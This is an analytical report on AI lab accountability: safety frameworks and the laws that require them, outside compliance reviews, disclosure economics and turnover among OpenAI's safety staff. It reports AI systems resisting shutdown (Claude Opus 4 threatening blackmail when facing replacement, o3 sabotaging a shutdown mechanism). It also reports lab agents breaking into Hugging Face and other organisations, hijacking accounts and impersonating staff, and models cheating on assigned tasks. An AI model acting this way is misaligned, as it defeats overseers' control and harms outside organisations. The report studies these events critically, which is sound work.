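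Labs can still show restraint without promising it first. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave access to selected technology partners instead, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies gave up sales, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than a policy's wording. Neither is conclusive, though, because Anthropic's announcement also advertised how powerful its model was, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack when it acted.

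### When the law requires a policy

Labs used to choose whether to publish a safety framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish one, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days of making it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will impose similar duties. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which also calls for a safety framework.

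These laws remove most of the credit a lab could get for merely having a policy. If the penalty for publishing nothing is large enough, the careless lab in the worked example will publish a policy too, in the vaguest wording the law allows. Anthropic may have lost an advantage partly through its own success, since it hoped its policy would shape legislation, and GovAI says frameworks like it served as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

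Keeping a policy could still distinguish one lab from another. In California, a company that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies with billions in revenue, but a public finding that a lab violated its framework could do more damage. Because the law requires companies to follow what they publish, a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A lab that still makes specific promises is taking a greater risk than it would have before the law, which makes those promises a stronger signal of its commitment.

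SB 53 does much less to discourage labs from rewriting their safety policies than from breaking them. A lab that expects to miss a requirement can change it beforehand, publish its reasons and stay within the law. Labs may therefore break fewer commitments but revise more of them. Because they have to publish their reasons, critics at least do not have to find the revisions by comparing two long documents.

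Labs can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. That may be sensible, because each law defines catastrophic risk differently. But it also means a lab could keep its most impressive promises in a document that regulators are less likely to enforce. The legal document is the better place to start for readers who want to know what a company is prepared to answer for in court.

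### Paying outsiders to check

Someone still has to check whether a lab follows its policy. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that labs hire independent reviewers to do this. The researchers distinguish these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the policy is good enough. A lab with a weak policy could therefore pass a compliance review.

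Reviews could improve a lab's conduct as well as report on it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviews could also help with the clauses that tie one lab's safeguards to another's. If a credible report showed that Anthropic was following its policy, OpenAI would have less excuse to assume otherwise.

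The researchers describe a range of possible reviews. At the minimal end, an accounting firm would read the lab's governance documents, and the lab would disclose only that a review had taken place. At the comprehensive end, an accounting firm and specialists in the field would examine technical systems and interview staff every year. The lab would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in the most important areas. The public would learn almost nothing from the minimal version, since a lab that failed its review could still announce that one had taken place.

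The main difficulty with third-party reviews is giving reviewers access to secrets. A reviewer who sees how a lab protects its model weights could leak the information or store it badly. One study counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Labs could reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open and having them work in a secure room. Reviews also take up staff time, and smaller companies may not be able to afford them. An inaccurate review could be worse than no review if it falsely reassured people.

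Independence is another problem, because the lab would choose and pay its own reviewer. Accounting firms have audit experience but know less about AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology, but there are few of them and they may depend on good relations with the labs. At least one of the paper's researchers works for METR, so METR may have a stake in the proposal. Homewood and colleagues suggest the two kinds of reviewer could work together.

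By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to outside compliance reviews. Anthropic promises one roughly every year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time, without judging whether they should have approved it. Anthropic also plans outside reviews of the Risk Reports, but it must commission one only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for it.

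Compliance also means little if a lab can relax the rule it failed to meet. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. The company argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it may well have been right. But a reviewer the following year would have checked only the six-month deadline. To catch such changes, the reviewer would also have to judge each model against the policy in force when its training began.

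## Do system cards and incident reports help or hurt a lab's reputation?

A system card or incident report has to describe what a model did, and some of that will be unflattering, unlike a safety policy, which a lab writes before it knows what its next model will do. Readers who judge only by what they hear may think worse of the lab that publishes than of a rival that keeps quiet. Economists have an argument that readers will instead think worse of the quiet rival, but it holds only if readers also draw conclusions from silence.

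### Why silence should look bad

Sellers often know more about their products than buyers do. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on when sellers reveal what they know. Economists call the best-known result, from 1981, "unraveling". If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, and buyers are rational, every seller will disclose, because buyers will assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

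Three hypothetical labs score 90, 60 and 30 out of 100 for carefulness. Outsiders know the scores but not which lab has which. While all three labs are silent, outsiders credit each with the average, 60. The best lab can gain 30 points by publishing a report that proves its score, so it publishes. Outsiders then credit each of the other two labs with 45, the average of 60 and 30. The middle lab can now gain 15 points by publishing, so it does too. Outsiders then know that the last lab's score is 30, even though it has published nothing.

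If real labs behaved like this, an alarming system card would not necessarily hurt the lab that published it, because readers would assume that labs that published nothing had worse problems.

### Why the theory often fails

Publishing usually has drawbacks. A system card takes staff time, may help attackers, and can supply evidence for a lawsuit. A lab may also worry that publishing one report will oblige it to publish the next, when the results could be worse. Suppose that, for each of the three labs, these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 20 points. The best lab still publishes, because it gains 30. The middle lab would gain only 15, so it stays silent, as does the worst lab. Outsiders credit both silent labs with 45, which is too low for the middle lab and too high for the worst.

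The theory also depends on people paying attention to the labs' reports. Suppose only one person in ten follows them, and everyone else still rates every lab 60. By publishing, the best lab would gain 30 points among that tenth but only 3 points overall, so even a small downside would stop it from publishing. If the other two labs published anyway, the worst lab would still average 57, because the people who follow the reports would rate it 30 and the rest would rate it 60.

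People who do pay attention can still be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player held information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the players who withheld information had predicted this correctly.

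No AI company took part in the game, so it supports only the general mechanism. But it suggests why specialists and the public might react differently when a lab doesn't publish a report. Specialists who review every major release get regular practice at guessing what a missing report means, while most newspaper readers get none.

Unraveling also depends on buyers being able to place every product on one scale of quality, but labs' reports are hard to compare that way. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examined eight release documents from four labs. Google DeepMind spread its safety claims about Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a longer safety report and a supplement on methods. Meta put everything about Muse Spark in one report, with separate assessments of the danger before and after safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o summed up each danger with a label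 such as "medium", which readers can easily remember while forgetting the test behind it.

According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. If readers can't tell a thorough report from a thin one, a careful lab gains less by publishing, and a careless lab can avoid suspicion with a thin one.

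Finally, the theory assumes that sellers know the quality of their products. A lab may fail to report an accident because it hasn't noticed it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one test, researchers gave the model access to the emails of an invented company. The emails revealed that a newer model would soon replace Claude, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the researchers prompted Claude to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, notes that the researchers had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting the shutdown and using manipulation.

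Headlines left out much of that context and said the model would scheme and blackmail. Some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Others objected to a different test in the card, in which the model reported unethical use to the authorities.

Some critics thought tests of this kind were unsound. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said they relied on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, lack basic scientific rigour. Krier works for a competitor, but the complaint has some merit, because an invented scenario that gives a model only two options shows that it can behave badly, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

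The episode does not seem to have done lasting harm to Anthropic's public reputation. Morning Consult found that net trust in the company rose slightly over a year that began a month before the headlines. Any damage was either short-lived or outweighed by whatever else improved the company's standing. Many people may have heard about the blackmail without connecting it to Anthropic, since most adults had no opinion of the company even at the end of that year.

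The disclosure probably helped the lab's reputation among specialists. Goldman called it transparent and wanted other companies to disclose as much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that system cards are mainly useful to a minority of people like him, who try to keep track of what the models can do.

Goldman worried that other labs would learn from the backlash to say less. They could also learn to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. Similarly, a lab that wants to avoid a blackmail story can skip the test. Skipping it would be worse than hiding the result, because even the lab would not know about the behaviour.

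### Cards that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. Goldman reports that an expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card that summer, although it had promised in its own framework to share test results.

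OpenAI's reason had some logic, since a model with no new capabilities may need less testing for catastrophic risks. But OpenAI decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models. When Anthropic later tested GPT-4.1, it was among the models most likely to help with misuse. Models that aren't the most capable on the market can still have problems that customers would want to know about.

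The public did not noticeably punish the labs that had kept quiet. Over the following year, Gemini gained more net trust than Anthropic. OpenAI lost some, but it had many other troubles that could explain the loss. Expert graders do look for missing documents, and those gaps may have contributed to xAI's poor grades.

Outside tests can also provide safety information that a lab hasn't published. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a web page of safety results for its models. Within days, the outside firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

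Withholding safety information might hurt a lab's reputation more if the gaps were easier to see. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. Free Systems' *Model Cards* tries to do something similar for AI by turning the labs' model cards into trading cards, so that readers can compare the safety evidence and spot what is missing.

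### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Labs can also publish a lot of results without showing that a model is safe. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from mid-2025, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew conclusions about danger from their test results. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests, and did so well on a fourth that OpenAI said the test was becoming less useful. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It did not explain why, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

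Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but did not explain what most of those thresholds meant.

Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full ability. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from one version of Claude, although the evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic says the two scores are not directly comparable. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.

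A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task on one try in five will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time, which is the relevant rate for a criminal who needs only one success.

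AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it chose striking examples of weak testing because too little is public for a systematic review. The examples therefore show that large errors happen, but not how often. A separate paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, finds gaps, and recommends greater transparency in several areas.

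### A system card from late 2026

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by giving reasons for its main conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. It judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, because it had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the threshold for novel weapons. On AI research, Anthropic said it was looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It said its internal measures did not show one and that outside testing supported this conclusion.

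The card also contains results that Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise. When tested as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The company ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

Readers still can't tell how close the model came to the threshold for novel weapons. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's next major card, from November. In one exercise, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but wants to know what numbers would have put it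 over.

Thezvi disputes Anthropic's conclusion that AI is speeding up AI research by less than a factor of 2. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. A range that reaches 3 is a poor basis for confidence that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic's threshold covers the overall pace of progress, so the objection is weaker if METR measured something narrower.

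Critics could not have had this argument about most of the 2025 reports, because the labs had not said what would change the labs' own minds. A more specific card gives critics more to attack, but it also lets a careful lab earn credit from people who check. Some of the underlying tests remain weak. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself warned, in a paper published on 13 November, that single questions and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real conversations.

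### How the break-ins of 2026 became public

A lab chooses which tests to report in a system card. It has less control over news of an accident, because the victim also knows some of what happened. In 2026, models from four labs entered outside organisations' systems without permission during tests.

| | What happened | Who made it public | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
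| Anthropic | Claude models entered three organisations' systems, starting in April; a fourth case emerged later | Anthropic, on 30 July and 9 September | Three to four months for the earliest case |
| Meta | A model entered an outside organisation's systems | Meta, in August | Unclear |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal, on 18 September | About four months |

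OpenAI had the shortest delay, but Hugging Face announced the attack first. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after that announcement. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

OpenAI was more candid in its longer report, in August. It disclosed that an internal team had noticed its models reaching the open internet by 26 May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the company conceded "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the openness but thought real trust in the people at OpenAI would be better.

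Outsiders then found further activity by OpenAI's agents. A German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that they had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers said the activity went beyond what its report described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI learned from an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, that its agents were behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. If they are right, OpenAI had not disclosed the RubyGems activity because it did not know its agents were responsible, which is hardly more reassuring than if it had concealed it.

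Anthropic announced its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases dated back to April. Anthropic had missed a fourth case in its review, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Coverage of the fourth case was more critical, and Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, presented it as part of a series.

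Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. A lab that only wanted to look safe would have had no reason to raise its estimate.

In August, Meta gave a defensive account of its incident, saying it had not involved an escape from a sealed test environment or a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

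Google told federal authorities and the three companies Gemini had hacked, but not the public. It argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google compared the episode to a bug bounty programme. The comparison is weak because companies that run such programmes invite people to look for flaws, which these three had not done. Critics called the episode a serious containment failure.

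The timing made Google's silence look worse. Irregular, which ran the Gemini test, had also taken part in evaluations linked to breaches at the other three labs. It says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic published by the end of that month and Meta in August, but Google said nothing for seven or eight weeks, until the Journal asked. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google had kept the incident "quiet for months".

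These delays are not unusual. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Companies fully explained the cause in 24% of cases and identified the exact model and version in 12%. The median probably understates the typical delay, because it excludes incidents that companies have not yet disclosed.

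Victims of an incident can sometimes publish faster than the companies responsible. In October, agents in a third-party evaluation involving the firm Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI described the incident in its own report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

The labs therefore had good reason to disclose, though not quite the reason the theory gives. Google's secret came out because a journalist learned of it and asked, not because outsiders inferred it from the company's silence. A lab that hides an incident risks having a victim, researcher, contractor or employee reveal it, and would then have to answer for both the incident and the secrecy.

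### Did better-regarded labs have fewer incidents?

The public record does not show that disclosing incidents hurt labs' reputations. Anthropic ranks first on the AI Safety Index and has disclosed four cases. OpenAI ranks second and had the most serious known attack. Meta, which ranks lower, has disclosed one case. xAI, the lowest-graded of the five labs in the main comparison, is not among the labs that reported break-ins linked to Irregular's tests.

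The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many risky tests a lab runs, how often they go wrong, how often the lab notices and how often anyone publishes, so that number alone doesn't show that xAI is the safest. The figures below are invented.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Risky test runs | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 5 | 50 |
| Actual incidents | 5 | 10 |
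| Share the lab notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 4 | 1 |

The careless lab's tests go wrong ten times as often, but it has a quarter as many public incidents. Nobody outside the labs knows the real figures for any of the first five rows, and even the labs are still counting. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Axios.

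The labs also shared a contractor, Irregular, which had accidentally left the Gemini test connected to the internet and given the invented target the same name as a real company. Irregular said the other labs had the same issue. A lab that hired a different firm might have avoided these incidents without being any more careful, although each lab is responsible for checking how its contractors run dangerous tests.

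How a model behaved after entering a real system may be more informative than the number of break-ins. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it identified its mistake, while Claude did not. If complete, this account counts in Google's favour, but it comes from Google, which has not said which version of Gemini was involved. The two companies' models also faced different situations.

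Running the same test on every lab's models would remove some of these differences. Despite the two labs' bad publicity in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places in Gray Swan's test for cheating on assigned tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But the test does not measure how well a lab contains a misbehaving model, and poor containment was the main failure in the Hugging Face attack.

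### Does admitting a risk cost a lab trust?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how an AI lab's admission of danger affects trust in that lab. Jin and colleagues tested how people interpret silence, not how they respond to admissions. We can't tell from the real cases either, because people learned about the incident and the admission at nearly the same time. Anger at OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident could be a reaction to the attack, to the missed warnings or to the August report that revealed them.

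The effect also seems to depend on the audience. Expert graders reward disclosure. Lawyers can use it as evidence, as California did when it sued OpenAI, and that risk gives every lab a reason to disclose less. Much of the public may judge AI companies as a group, since young Americans polled weeks after the Hugging Face attack distrusted Anthropic's chief executive at least as much as OpenAI's.

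A lab's general warnings about AI can also hurt its reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. In *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same organisation, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) contrast the share sale with Anthropic's warnings that AI could threaten human existence. The sale still raised more than $81 billion. Someone who believes the warnings can reasonably think better of Anthropic for giving them and worse of it for building the technology anyway.

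An experiment could separate the effect of an accident on a lab's reputation from the effect of how people learn about it, which are mixed together in real cases. Researchers could give everyone the same description of an imaginary lab and tell all but one group about the same accident. One group would read that the lab had announced it within a week, another that a newspaper had uncovered it after four months, and a third that the victim had revealed it first. Comparing trust among these three groups would show how much trust a lab gains by disclosing an accident itself. Comparing them with the group that heard of no accident would show whether the lab would have been trusted more if nobody had found out.

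## How high is turnover among safety staff?

Safety turnover is the share of a lab's safety staff who leave or move to other work in a given period. Calculating it requires knowing how many people held safety jobs at the start of the period and how many of them later left those jobs. The labs do not seem to publish either number. Outsiders instead have news about individuals, most of them senior and most of them at OpenAI.

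### OpenAI's safety leaders and teams since 2024

OpenAI has changed its safety leadership so often that journalists publish timelines of the changes. The Next Web, in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and Gizmodo both published one in July 2026. The table below adds later events and some that those timelines omitted. "Reassignment" means that a person moved to other work inside the company, and "reorganisation" means that a team was broken up or rearranged. "Departure" means that a person left but public accounts do not make clear whose decision it was.

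| Date | Person or team | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, heads of Superalignment | Left the company | Resignation |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team | OpenAI dissolved it | Reorganisation |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, head of Preparedness | Moved to work on AI reasoning | Reassignment |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, alignment lead | Left for Anthropic | Resignation |
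| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Left to do independent policy work | Resignation |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team | OpenAI spread its staff among other teams | Reorganisation |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, safety lead | Left, and later joined a start-up | Departure |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of Preparedness | Became an intern on a healthcare team | Reassignment |
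| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health | Left the company | Departure |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Joined from Anthropic as head of Preparedness | Appointment |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months | Reorganisation |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, head of Mission Alignment | Became "chief futurist" | Reassignment |
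| May 2026 | Aleksander Madry | Left the company | Resignation |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams | Left the company | Departure |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Left the company | Resignation |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Left as OpenAI merged safety with research | Departure |
| July 2026 | Preparedness team | OpenAI split its work by subject | Reorganisation (disputed) |
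| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Left after less than a year | Departure |
| September 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers | OpenAI fired them | Dismissal |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports | Left the company | Resignation |
| October 2026 | Aleksander Madry | Came back to work on safety | Return |

No further senior safety departure seems to have made the news by early December 2026.

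Adding up the rows would exaggerate the losses. Madry appears three times, and when he resigned in May 2026, he had already been out of the Preparedness job for nearly two years. He said he was leaving to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October he announced his return and described his time away as more of a sabbatical, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He now works with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though neither man has given Madry's formal title, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

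News reports also describe the same job differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026), India TV calls him "the safety lead", which sounds much more senior.

The post of head of safety systems at OpenAI has been fairly stable. Weng held it until 2024, Heidecke, who had worked at OpenAI since 2021, held it for about two years, and Saachi Jain then took over on an interim basis. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to playing the drums in Spinal Tap, the spoof rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but the people it lists held several different jobs.

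OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable than that post. The company announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people, and had dissolved it by May 2024. Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When Brundage left, he arranged to transfer some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team, according to his farewell message, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI then disbanded Mission Alignment too. A project that moved between these two teams would have lost its team twice in a year and a half, even if everyone working on it had stayed at the company.

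Separately from the resignations, OpenAI fired three researchers who worked on safety in September. It suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Their departures count towards safety turnover whichever account is right.

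### How long did each head of Preparedness serve?

The clearest example of repeated turnover in a single job is the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The tenures below are approximate because OpenAI did not publicly announce when Madry or Candela moved.

| Head of Preparedness | Start | End | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | Late March 2025 | 8 months |
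| Vacant | Late March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 10 months |
| Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | Unclear | 6 months if the post ended in July; 10 months by early December if he still holds it |

Madry's seven months start from the publication of the first Preparedness Framework, the date Obsolete gives for the team's founding. He joined OpenAI earlier in 2023, so he may have led the work for somewhat longer. The date for Candela comes from an April 2025 LinkedIn post in which he wrote that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier.

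OpenAI had no named head of Preparedness for about a third of the period from December 2023 to July 2026. According to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026), the company did not advertise the job, with base pay of up to $555,000, until December 2025, about nine months after Candela moved.

Several teams shared the work during the vacancy. OpenAI told Obsolete that Agarwal was in effect running the governance side as chair of the Safety Advisory Group. That group has one-year terms, so some of its turnover is deliberate.

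Still, a vacancy that long is a poor sign for a job that OpenAI considered worth half a million dollars a year. Short tenures also mean that the people who write safety rules may not be there to apply them. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the second Preparedness Framework, but he left the post about three weeks before the company published it.

Madry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI after leaving the job. A count of resignations would have left out both changes, so a measure of safety turnover has to include reassignments.

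### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a statement also quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

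The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on how the company now divides the work. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for particular subjects, including biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job.

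Constantin and OpenAI disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. Constantin, whose article relied on the Financial Times, concluded that no single team now had an overview of the risks. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has such an overview. But Jain had become interim head of safety systems only that July and had many other responsibilities, so she may have had less time for Preparedness than someone who worked only on that.

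OpenAI's statement also did not mention Scandinaro, whom it had hired six months earlier to lead the team. If he still led it, naming him would have been the simplest way to rebut the report. The omission suggests that his post had changed or disappeared, although a short press statement is weak evidence.

The reorganisation may have added almost nothing to safety turnover, even if the Financial Times was right that the team no longer existed. A biologist who runs the same tests for a new manager has not left safety work. OpenAI could show that the change was minor by publishing how many people assessed catastrophic risks before and after July, and who now compares the results across subjects.

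### Was the 2024 exodus larger than normal?

The only available count of OpenAI's wider safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, which means that about 14 people, or about 47%, had left.

Some of them would have left anyway. If *a* is the share of staff who leave in an ordinary year and *m* is the number of months covered, the expected number of leavers from a group of 30 is:

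30 × (1 − (1 − *a*)^(*m*/12))

The term 1 − *a* is the share who stay for a full year. The exponent adjusts that share to the period covered, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share who leave.

There is no reliable figure for ordinary attrition at AI labs in 2024, so it makes sense to try a moderate value of 20% and a high value of 40%. SignalFire's two-year retention figure for OpenAI implies annual losses of about 18%, and the hiring data discussed earlier imply about 21% for its researchers and engineers. The high value is well above both estimates.

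The period is also uncertain. Kokotajlo described an exodus "in 2024" and spoke to Goldman in late August, which suggests about eight months. The table also includes figures for twelve months, in case he was counting from before the new year.

| Ordinary annual attrition | Expected leavers in 8 months | Expected leavers in 12 months | Kokotajlo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 40% | 9 | 12 | 14 |

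If ordinary attrition is 20% a year, OpenAI's loss of 14 of these 30 people is more than twice what would be expected, whether they left over eight months or twelve. If it is 40% a year and they left over twelve months, the loss is only two more than expected. Ordinary attrition alone would explain 14 departures in eight months if the annual rate were about 61%.

Chance could explain some of the gap. If each person decided independently and ordinary attrition were 40% a year, a group of 30 would lose 14 or more people in eight months about 3% of the time. But colleagues often leave together, particularly when a company dissolves their team, so large losses are more common than that calculation implies.

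Another rough comparison comes from The Obsolete Newsletter, which checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI when the papers came out, five remained in October 2024, a loss of around 30% a year over about five years. The group is unusual, though, because it includes people who left to found Anthropic. If they left over safety, 30% is too high to use as an ordinary rate.

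Kokotajlo's count has weaknesses however turnover is calculated. He had left OpenAI months earlier, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for news of later departures. Both of his numbers are approximate. He was also a public critic of the company, and he decided who counted as working on AGI safety. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but did not address the number.

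The leavers are easier to check than the size of the original group. Goldman names ten, and Kokotajlo makes eleven. In a group of 30, eleven departures in eight months would still be far above the four expected from ordinary attrition of 20% a year. But if Kokotajlo drew the group too narrowly and 60 people were really doing this work, the same rate would predict about eight departures, and eleven would be unremarkable.

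His count also leaves out new recruits. OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in the year after November 2023, but the count doesn't show how many of the 14 people who left were replaced. Even replacing all of them would restore only the size of the group, not the experience it lost.

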